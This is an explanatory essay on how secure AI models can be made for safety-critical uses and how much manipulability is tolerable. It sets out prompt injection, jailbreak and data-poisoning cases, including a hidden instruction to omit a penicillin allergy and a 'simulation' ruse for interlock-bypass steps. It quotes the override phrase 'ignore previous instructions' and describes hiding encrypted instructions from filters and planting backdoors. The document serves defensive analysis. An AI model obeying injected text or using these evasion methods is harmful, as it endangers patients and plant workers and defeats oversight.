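# How secure AI models can be made for safety-critical uses, and how much remaining manipulability is acceptable

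## What security means for an AI model in a safety-critical system

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include car brakes, airliner flight controls, hospital infusion pumps and the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants. Engineers have used computers to control such equipment for decades and have developed methods for showing that these computers very rarely fail dangerously. Artificial intelligence (AI) models now work inside some of these systems or alongside them. Cars use them to recognise signs and pedestrians, hospitals use them to help read scans, and language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarise a patient's notes or advise a plant operator.

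AI models have a weakness of their own, in that attackers can often change what a model does without breaking into the computer that runs it. A sticker on a road sign or a sentence in a document may be enough. No known defence stops every such attack. Anyone who wants to use a model where lives depend on it therefore has to ask how close its security can come to that of conventional computer systems, and how much of the remaining weakness is acceptable.

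### Behaviour learned from data

An engineer who wants a valve to open at a certain pressure can write a line of code that compares the sensor reading with the limit, and a colleague can check the line by reading it. Nobody can write such a line for recognising a child in the road, because nobody can list all the arrangements of pixels that show one.

An AI model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Modern models have millions or billions of them, and developers set their values by training the model. In supervised learning, a common method, a training algorithm takes examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "stop sign" or "speed limit", and adjusts the parameters to reduce a measure of the model's error. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute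 of Standards and Technology, separates this training stage from the deployment stage, in which the finished model handles new, unlabelled inputs. The distinction matters for security because an attacker can interfere at either stage.

Training produces a set of numbers with no rule that a person can simply read off, so developers find out what the model has learned mostly by testing it, and the results can surprise them. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. The report says that the data are in effect the specification of a learned component, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible camera image in combination with every possible laser scan. Engineers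 have to assume that the model behaves smoothly between training examples, so that an input lying between two of them gets an answer between theirs. This assumption often holds, but attackers look for inputs where it fails.

### Four ways to manipulate a model

An attacker can alter an input, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. Such an input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues cite well-known driving cases in which doctored images led models to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane. A human driver might see nothing wrong with such a sign, or might see a few stickers and stop anyway. Researchers have also attacked audio and video models.

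Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because the developer's instructions reach them in the same stream of text as the material they are to work on. An attacker places text in that material, and the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise referral letters, and one letter contains a sentence, in white type on a white page, telling the model to leave out the patient's penicillin allergy. The doctor who asked for the summary did nothing wrong, but may prescribe penicillin because nothing in the summary looks odd.

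In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gives a model an input that makes it produce what its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. For example, a developer might train an assistant for maintenance staff at a chemical plant to refuse any request for ways to bypass a safety interlock, the device that stops a machine when a guard is open. A technician in a hurry to restart the line could tell the assistant that the plant is only a simulation for a training course, and the assistant might then supply the steps.

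In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, tampering with training data to change how the finished model behaves. For example, they might add a few hundred images to a collection of chest scans, each showing a tumour but labelled "healthy" and marked with a small white square in one corner. The finished model could then read ordinary scans well but call any scan with the square healthy. Hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present is called a backdoor, and tests on ordinary scans would not reveal this one.

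The hospital and plant cases are invented examples of real techniques. Other attacks steal training data or copy the model. Those matter for privacy and business, but they don't change the model's behaviour.

The seriousness of these risks depends on who is attacking, so a claim that a model is secure means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs or extract private information. The attacker may control the inputs, part of the training data, the model's parameters or its source code, or may only be able to send queries and see the answers. The attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from complete (a white-box attack) to almost none (a black-box attack). A defence that stops a teenager with stickers may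 do nothing against a firm that supplies labelled images.

Residual manipulability is the influence that an attacker within a given threat model can still exert on a model's behaviour after all defences are in place. Standards more often use the term residual risk, which also counts the resulting harm and so depends on how the model is used. A language model that drafts summaries may be easy to mislead, but the residual risk may be small if a pharmacist checks every prescription against the original record. The risk would be large if the same model directly controlled an infusion pump.

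### Safety and security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses intent to distinguish safety, which concerns harm from faults and accidents, from security, which concerns harm that people intend. It illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy channel. To catch accidental errors, the sender adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if noise has garbled the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. A checksum is useless against deliberate tampering, because whoever alters the message can compute a new checksum to match. To detect tampering, the sender needs an authentication code, which does a similar job but depends on a secret key that the intruder lacks.

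Not everyone separates safety from security this way. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. The distinction is still useful because a system can have either property without the other. A self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical system may be secure against data theft but unsafe because of biases it learned. In a safety-critical system, though, a security breach can quickly become a safety problem. For example, a car that runs a stop sign because somebody taped over it does the same damage as one that runs it because snow covered the sign.

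### How safety standards set targets

Safety engineers decide how rare a dangerous failure has to be and design to that figure, rather than requiring that equipment never fail. The most general standard for this is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. Machinery, process plants and nuclear power have their own versions of it.

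In its overview of the standard, the IEC (2022) defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. The analysis covers one safety function at a time. In one example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. A hazard analysis establishes what the function must do, and then a risk assessment establishes how reliably it must do it, given the risk society tolerates and any other protection in place. The result is a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 for the least demanding functions to 4 for the most.

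For functions that run continuously or must act more than once a year, IEC 61508 expresses each level as a rate of dangerous failures per hour. For functions that act less often, such as many emergency shutdowns, it uses the probability that the function fails when needed, which determines how much the function reduces the risk.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in | Risk reduction, for rarely used functions |
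|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A hundred thousand hours is a little over eleven years of continuous running, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, including its sensor, logic and valve, so an AI model has no SIL of its own.

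Aviation has a similar figure, and its origin is rougher than one might expect. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades failures by their consequences in its guidance for makers of large aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a "major" failure condition may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours at most, a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one, which kills several people and usually destroys the aeroplane, about once in a billion. The last number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at around one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. Adding up every hazard to check it against that allowance proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and gave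 each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The target therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. The design must also ensure that no single failure, however improbable, can lead to catastrophe. The FAA does not accept the billion-hour figure as sufficient where experience indicates that the failure can occur.

### Random failures and chosen ones

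All these figures are rates, which suit events that happen by chance. Relays wear out and ice forms on wings often enough for engineers to count. The FAA publishes accepted probabilities for safety analyses, such as a one in 100 chance per flight hour of meeting icing with unusually large supercooled drops. It offers these figures only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", and its definition of an external event, which covers ice, lightning and bird strikes, excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. Aircraft makers have separate documents for security. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal to certify AI along aviation lines, states explicitly that aviation practice models failures as natural, random occurrences and not as the product of malice.

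Besides failures from worn-out parts, the safety standard IEC 61508 covers systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, software or maintenance. According to the IEC, systematic failures were the main reason for inventing integrity levels. The IEC cites a study of 34 incidents with control systems, in which more than 60% of the failures had their primary cause in the stages before the system entered service, and 44% in the specification alone. A systematic failure is quite similar to the weakness of a learned model, because the flaw is present from the first day and the same conditions trigger it every time. Disciplined specification, review and testing remove many such flaws. Those that remain are tolerable because ordinary operation hardly ever produces the conditions that trigger them.

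An attacker can deliberately create the conditions that make a model fail. Suppose a camera sends a car's model 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour, and the model dangerously misreads one frame in a trillion. If the frames were independent random draws (real video is not), this would happen about once every nine million hours, which falls within the range for SIL 2. But if an attacker finds one of the misread frames and can reproduce it on a sign well enough for the effect to survive changes of distance and angle, the failure occurs each time a car with that model drives past. The nine-million-hour estimate then no longer applies, even though the model has not changed.

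Language models are nowhere near such figures, even without a determined attacker. Levy and Perl cite tests in which minor syntax changes switched leading models between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5 to 20 percent of the time.

Random testing offers little protection against someone deliberately searching for inputs that make a model fail. RoMA, the method Levy and Perl want regulators to use, applies many small random changes to an input, records how confident the model becomes in its highest-scoring wrong answer, and uses this to estimate the chance that a random change produces an error. They state that the resulting certificate covers the model's own errors, not attacks. Even if an estimate of one in a million is accurate, some inputs may still cause errors, and an attacker could find one.

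Attacks can also undermine redundancy. Two independent sensors that each fail in one hour out of 100,000 will fail together in about one hour out of ten billion, and designers use this calculation to reach failure rates that no single component could. It only works if the failures are independent. The FAA counts failures with a common cause as a single failure, and an attacker can be a common cause. For example, two copies of a model will probably misread the same doctored sign at the same time.

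No obvious rate can replace the old failure rate. How often attacks happen depends on what attackers stand to gain, and a method that works can spread. Some security standards grade protection by the attacker's resources, such as skill and equipment, instead of by a failure rate, but standards written specifically for AI are still new. Attackers also search conventional software for bugs that no customer would meet by accident, but its engineers can usually find the faulty line and correct it.

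## What protects conventional software and what a learned model lacks

Conventional software can be secured because engineers can write down what a program should do, keep an attacker's data from running as instructions, find and correct a faulty line, and, if the program is small enough, prove that it does what they wrote down. Learned models fall short on all four, but how far short depends on which conventional software they are compared with.

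Ordinary commercial software has many vulnerabilities. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), part of an annual ranking of software weaknesses, draws on 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities. Certified flight computers do far better. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify its software, meaning to check that it meets its specification and safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby have spent decades on assurance, the work of justifying claims that critical systems will very rarely do harm. The most strongly assured software consists of a few small programs with a mathematical proof of correctness. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel.

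### A written specification

The flight computer is the fair comparison, since many websites never had a full specification. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how engineers develop one. The engineers first describe the environment, including the aircraft, its sensors and the weather. Then they write requirements for what the system must do. For example, an autopilot in altitude-hold mode must keep the aircraft within some range of its set height. They also look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command, and add safety requirements to prevent them. The specification then sets out how the system will work.

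According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025), checking the result takes three steps. Engineers must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program matches the specification, and that anything in the program that does not come from the requirements is harmless. For example, a project that needs a few trigonometric functions may install a whole mathematical library, and engineers must then check that the unused functions can do no damage.

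For a camera model that detects pedestrians, engineers can write the requirement, such as finding every person within some distance of the car, but they can't specify it in terms of pixels. They therefore have no specification to check the program against. They also can't check that any parts of the model not needed for the requirement are harmless, a step that should catch backdoors, because nobody can sort millions of parameters into those that serve the requirement and those that don't.

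Without a specification, it is hard even to define a break-in. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident, so no human analyst sees it. The attacker has stolen no password and altered no database, and a conventional test would find every server intact. The paper proposes that testers define failure by the system's purpose, which here is to sort incidents accurately. That seems sensible, but it gives testers only a list of outcomes to avoid, not a description of correct behaviour for every input.

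Conventional specifications can also be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all modern aircraft failures to the requirements or the analysis behind them. A program can match its specification and still crash an aircraft. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they write, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. But investigators could find the mistake by comparing what the software did with what its designers had asked for.

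### A boundary between instructions and data

For this property even an ordinary web application makes a demanding comparison. Most websites keep their records in a database and fetch them with commands in SQL, a database language. Suppose a hospital's booking page asks for a surname, and the programmer builds the command by pasting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE surname = '...'`

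A visitor who types `Smith' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true. The database then returns every patient's appointments. This attack, SQL injection, is nearly 30 years old.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder where the surname belongs, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database engine never interprets that text as part of the command, so it looks for a patient with the surname "Smith' OR 'a'='a" and finds nobody. Cleverer text will not help the attacker, because the engine will treat it as a surname too.

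In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C considers it dangerous to assume, as many security engineers do, that prompt injection has the same kind of solution as SQL injection, which it resembles. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. The developer's instructions and an attacker's hidden sentence both arrive in that one sequence. The model has no equivalent of the placeholder, and nothing forces it to treat the hidden sentence only as data.

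Developers can train a model to give their own instructions priority, label outside text as data, or scan that text for attacks. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but points out that they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is especially weak, because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways.

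The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting a phrase from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. That paper tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to keep its own authority separate from the user's.

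Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user who wants output in a certain file must give the compiler a capability for it, and no ordinary user has one for the billing file. Capabilities can therefore cure the classical confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model's confusion cannot be cured because it lies in how the model processes text. He recommends limiting what a confused model can do rather than trying to keep all hostile text out. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, a language model may be the wrong tool.

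David C predicts cautiously that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. This is an engineer's judgement about current models, separate from the mathematical proofs that perfect guardrails are impossible. The article perhaps overstates the success of conventional practice when it says that SQL injection is now rare on websites. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before. The ranking covers recorded flaws in all kinds of software, so both claims can be true, but many programmers evidently still paste text into commands even though a complete remedy exists. Developers of language models have no such remedy for prompt injection.

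The SQL comparison doesn't apply directly to image classifiers, because they don't take instructions in this sense. But a camera model has a related problem. A sticker on a sign reaches it as pixels like any others, and its designers have no reliable way to mark which pixels come from a vandal's sticker rather than the sign itself.

### Faults that engineers can locate and patch

Linux, the operating-system kernel in Android phones and much of the internet's infrastructure, shows that conventional software, like AI models, can have many serious security flaws, but also that these can be repaired. It has more than 40 million lines of code. In October 2026 OpenAI set AI agents to search the latest version for flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that one run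 found 948 such flaws, at an average cost of $1,279 each in computing fees. These are OpenAI's own figures, but Linux maintainers soon began acting on some of the findings.

The same run produced a patch for each flaw. After ten days, maintainers had fixed 61 of them, and patches for another 43 were in preparation. Most of the flaws remained open, and a patch protects only the machines on which it is installed.

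OpenAI's agents built 1,169 working attacks but found only 948 flaws, because several attacks could exploit the same flaw. Correcting that flaw stops all of them. OpenAI also told its patch-writing model to perform "variant analysis", a check that the patch is complete, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. Tracing an attack to its cause still takes care. In an early run, human reviewers found that 20 of the agents' 200 claimed successes had exploited a different flaw from the one the agents reported.

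Repair is part of aviation's safety system. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents, investigators look for causes, and the FAA orders corrections or, in extreme cases, grounds the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults considerably improves long-run safety, even if aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

Retraining is the nearest equivalent to a patch for a learned model, but it is much less precise. If a developer learns that a car's model misreads a sign with a certain sticker on it, they can add correctly labeled photographs of the sign to the training data and retrain. The new model will probably read that sign correctly. But retraining adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other signs, so the developer cannot confine the change the way a programmer can confine a patch to a few lines of code.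 A slightly different sticker may work just as well as the old one, and the developer cannot tell from the parameters whether retraining removed the weakness or only taught the model to read those photographs.

Software patches also break things, and careful teams rerun their tests after each one. But a programmer can read the code to see which other parts of the program depend on the changed lines, and so has some idea where to look for problems.

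Bloomfield and Rushby use an example about bias to show that choosing the training data gives developers little control over a model. Developers who want a model to ignore race may delete it from the data, but the model can reconstruct it from postcodes. In 2024, the two reviewed corporate and national safety frameworks for advanced AI and found that the proposed remedies consisted of adjusting the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). They compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse.

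Retraining would be more like patching if researchers could trace a failure to particular parameters. They have had some success linking learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but in 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby judged this still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

### Code small enough to prove correct

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. The seL4 kernel has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, far fewer than most (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). Its developers left out everything that could run outside the kernel, including file systems and device drivers. They then wrote a formal specification of the rest and proved, with software checking each step, that the code does what the specification says. The proof rules out whole classes of attack, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. In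 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. The Chinese carmaker NIO now uses the kernel in its electric cars.

The first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of code, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so doubling the specification takes about four times the work. If engineers could split a specification of size *n* into *k* independent modules, the total effort would fall from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*. Heiser calls this very optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original and the parts of a minimal kernel depend heavily on one another. No one is likely to produce such a proof for all of Linux soon.

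Even this proof has limits. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, an account of the original work, says that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs: about 340 lines of low-level assembly code and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, the hardware works correctly, and devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets cannot leak does not cover leaks through timing.

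One of the assumptions failed in practice. seL4's release notes for version 16.0.0 (July 2026) describe a critical bug that let a program with certain permissions crash the kernel on some older Arm processors. Verified configurations had the bug too, because the proof assumed that the kernel managed the processor's cache correctly. A second critical bug, which let an attacker run code inside the kernel, affected only an unverified configuration. The release fixes both bugs, and the notes identify the configurations and versions affected by each. Because the project had published its assumptions, anyone looking for remaining bugs knew where to start.

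The main obstacle to proving a neural network correct is specifying what correct behavior is, rather than the network's size. The program that runs a network can be short, since it consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition. Engineers could prove that this program does its arithmetic correctly, which would show that the model computes the output its parameters determine. But that output can be a misreading of a doctored stop sign, so a useful proof would also need a specification of what a stop sign looks like.

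Researchers can prove narrower properties, for example that small changes to a given image won't alter the model's answer. Bloomfield and Rushby note that these methods had so far worked only on systems much simpler than the object detector in a self-driving car. They add that engineers ultimately want accurate perception rather than a steady answer.

### Why testing cannot replace understanding

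Since a model's developers can neither specify nor prove its behaviour, they test it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot support the confidence that critical systems need. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failure. To support the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to test for about a billion hours, which would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

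Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft because engineers have examined the design and construction and have reasons to believe that few or no faults remain. If they are 95% confident that the system has none, *n* hours of testing without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours. Regulators also don't need a prediction covering the whole billion hours at the start. A new type with few aircraft might need support for 100,000 hours in its first year, which takes 10,000 hours of testing, and each year of safe flying adds evidence for the next.

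The argument depends on that prior confidence, which comes from understanding how the system works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for most learned components, because training produces behaviour by trial and adjustment on examples and leaves no design for an engineer to review. They therefore trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can assure in the usual way.

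Some of their remarks on language models now seem wrong. Their claim that a model's utterances are "simply unconnected with the way the world works" is hard to reconcile with an AI system that finds 948 exploitable flaws in Linux. But this doesn't weaken the argument about assurance, because a system can be very capable without anybody being able to explain why it will behave well on the next input.

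Developers can make conventional software understandable if they accept high costs and strict limits on complexity, as the makers of flight computers and seL4 do. Few people understand the rest, including most websites and much of Linux. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) cites a joint initiative of US defence and cybersecurity agencies which found that organisations often cannot verify the software they depend on, after decades of spending more on producing software than on understanding it. Nobody yet knows how to make a large neural network as understandable as a flight computer or seL4, even at high cost.

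Bloomfield and Rushby allow that statistical testing might be enough for some less critical uses. The tests would have to be a random sample of the situations the system will meet in service, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that typical AI benchmarks don't meet this standard. Statistical testing also assumes that the future will resemble the past, an assumption that an attacker can deliberately violate.

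## Mathematical limits on securing a model

Developers cannot yet prove a large model secure, mainly because they have no full specification to prove it against. Several researchers have tried to prove that certain defences can never work completely, so a safety standard that requires zero manipulability may be impossible to meet. But an impossibility proof applies only to systems that satisfy its premises. Many of these proofs assume a chatbot that accepts any text from anyone, which is not true of a model that only reads four pressure sensors.

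### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. Guardrails here include everything from prompt filters to safety training and monitoring. Apostol Vassilev is also first author on NIST's catalogue of attacks. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and a month later NIST announced that there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

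In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, finite set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but usually no program much shorter than the list itself can print the results of a million coin tosses. Chaitin showed that for any system of proof there is a number *n* such that the system can never prove that any particular string requires a program longer than *n* bits, even though almost all long strings do.

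A program could search through all possible proofs in the system until it found one showing that some string needs more than a million bits, and then print that string. The search program might take 10,000 bits, plus about 20 to write down the number one million. If it succeeded, a program of about 10,020 bits would have printed a string proven to need more than a million. So it can never succeed, provided the system proves only true statements.

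Vassilev runs the same search over the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many of these, since anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with irrelevant text, but only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer. Some blocked prompts must therefore need longer programs to generate them, but for a large enough *n*, no checker can prove that any particular prompt does. Vassilev concludes that every policy will miss some adversarial prompts.

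This conclusion doesn't follow. No checker can prove the sentence "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits", but a filter only has to determine whether the prompt breaks the policy. Suppose a policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and for some of them nobody can prove how long the shortest program that outputs them is. A one-line filter still blocks them all. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, so a proof that harmful prompts must get through needs a premise that the filter lets useful prompts through. Vassilev's proof has no such premise.

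A real model's context window limits the length of its prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second proof for this case. If short programs can output every blocked prompt, the sentence about program length is false for all of them, and Vassilev counts this as a success because no checker can prove a false sentence. But proving the theorem requires a *true* sentence that no checker can prove, and here there isn't one. If some blocked prompt does need a long program, the argument is the same as before and has the same gap. A perfect filter for a finite set of prompts exists in principle, as a table that lists each prompt with the right verdict. Nobody could build it, since 27 characters (the alphabet and a space) already make about 10¹⁴³ strings of length 100. Gödel's theorem doesn't address this practical obstacle.

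Vassilev may still be right that every practical set of guardrails has holes. Elsewhere in the article he gives a better reason, that language is ambiguous. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Even the impossible table would fail here, because the right verdict depends on who is asking. His practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. He recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage, with the aim of making attacks harder. There seems to be no published reply to the article yet.

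### What a perfect filter would have to decide

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) adds the premise that a guard must be useful, so an exact guard has to pass all permitted outputs and block all others. The paper calls a policy decidable if some program can correctly determine, for every possible output, whether the policy permits it. For a model that can produce any text, an exact guard exists only if the policy is decidable. This is almost true by definition, since the guard would be such a program.

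If a policy is undecidable, a guard that never passes a forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. If it blocked only finitely many, a programmer could list those as exceptions and get an exact guard, which cannot exist. The result doesn't show how much usefulness is lost, because the permitted outputs that the guard blocks could be a large share of what users want or strings that nobody would ever ask for.

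Some policies that sound ordinary are undecidable. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will ever delete a patient's record. If we added a last line that deletes a record to any harmless program, the new program would delete the record only if the original finished, so the filter could tell whether any harmless program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs. Rice's theorem extends the result to every nontrivial property of what programs do, and Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues apply it to language models that read or write code in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but note that malware detection is hard in practice too.

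Their other result holds for outputs of limited length. A user can ask a model to shift each letter of its answer three places along the alphabet, so that "bypass" becomes "ebsdvv", and then shift the letters back to read it. Glukhov and colleagues require a filter to treat an encoded text as it would the original if the user can decode it. They also assume that the model can apply any reversible encoding and that the filter has no information about which one the user chose. If the filter forbids one text, any other text could be an encoding of it, so the filter must forbid that text too. A consistent filter therefore has to permit everything or nothing.

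The argument is valid, but its premises are extreme. Under them, even a weather forecast is suspect, because two people could have agreed that it stands for a recipe for nerve gas. A filter that also saw the conversation might notice the request for an encoding, but Glukhov and colleagues reply that users can write this request as a program whose effect a filter may not be able to predict. They add that an attacker can avoid encodings by asking for harmless-looking parts of ransomware in separate conversations and then assembling them.

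This argument is weaker for safety-critical systems because the recipient is often a machine. An infusion pump that receives "lqfuhdvh grvh" won't shift the letters back and increase the dose. Encoded outputs help attackers who want to extract forbidden knowledge much more than those who want to make equipment misbehave. Glukhov and colleagues suggest restricting a model to a list of approved inputs or outputs, which makes a chatbot much less useful but may suit a controller.

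### Filters that run faster than the model

Even a decidable policy may take too long to check. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to show that for some models, no prompt filter can work if it must run much faster than the model and nearly always accept prompts from an innocent source. The second condition rules out blocking everything. They argue that there would be little reason to buy a filter as powerful as the model, since its owner could use it in place of the model.

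The attack hides an instruction in the random choices used to generate a prompt. When a language model writes a prompt, it picks each word at random from a weighted list, so different random numbers give different prompts that all read naturally. The attacker replaces the random numbers with an encrypted instruction, which looks random to anyone without the key. The prompt may read like a question about gardening. The target model, which the researchers design for this purpose, recovers the numbers from the words, finds the key, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

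The key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that nobody can shorten without a secret. One such puzzle is to square a number many times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time, where *n* is the product of two primes that only the sender knows. With *n* = 77, squaring 2 ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. A sender who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip most of the squarings. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, the sender can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16, the same answer. With primes hundreds of digits long and enough squarings, the sender can still find the answer quickly and the model has time to do the full calculation, but the filter does not.

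Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check the model's answers. They construct a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, even if the filter is slower and more powerful than the model. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, prompt filters fail even when they have as much time as the model. This result resembles the undetectable backdoors cryptographers have built into other kinds of model.

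These are existence proofs, and Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct is contrived. Nobody has shown that an ordinary commercial model would decode a hidden instruction of this sort and solve the puzzle. They argue that vulnerabilities that once looked artificial later led to real thefts, such as the loss of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. The warning is fair, but their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe goes further than the theorems, which show only that filters cannot make *every* model safe. Even so, a hospital buying a model from a supplier it doesn't trust cannot use a fast filter to rule out that the model is one of the unsafe ones.

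Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a rewriter cannot make every prompt safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. For example, suppose prompts lie along a line, ordered by a harm score from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 count as safe. The rewriter must leave prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because its rewrites change smoothly along the line, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe.

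By itself, this result covers only prompts on the threshold. To show that clearly harmful prompts also survive rewriting, Bhatt and colleagues have to assume that the harm score rises steeply near the threshold, faster than the rewriter can lower it. They checked about 360 theorems with Lean, a proof-checking program, but as with seL4, this verifies the reasoning, not whether the premises describe real prompts. Two different prompts differ by at least one character, so real text has gaps, which the proof fills with imaginary prompts. The theorem does not cover filters that refuse some prompts, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge, and most filters can do this.

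### Behaviour that training leaves behind

Developers can also try to remove bad behaviour by training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if training leaves any of it, however rare, some prompt will bring it out. They treat a language model as a mixture of two probability distributions over text, one badly behaved and one well behaved. Before any prompt, the bad distribution has a small weight α and the good one has weight 1 − α.

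A prompt changes these weights in the way that evidence changes a detective's suspicions. If the text so far looks like the bad writer's work, the model gives more weight to the bad writer when it continues. The quantity β measures how far apart the two writers are, and each sentence typical of the bad writer multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β. To bring the whole model within a margin ε of the bad writer's behaviour, the attacker needs a prompt of at most this many sentences:

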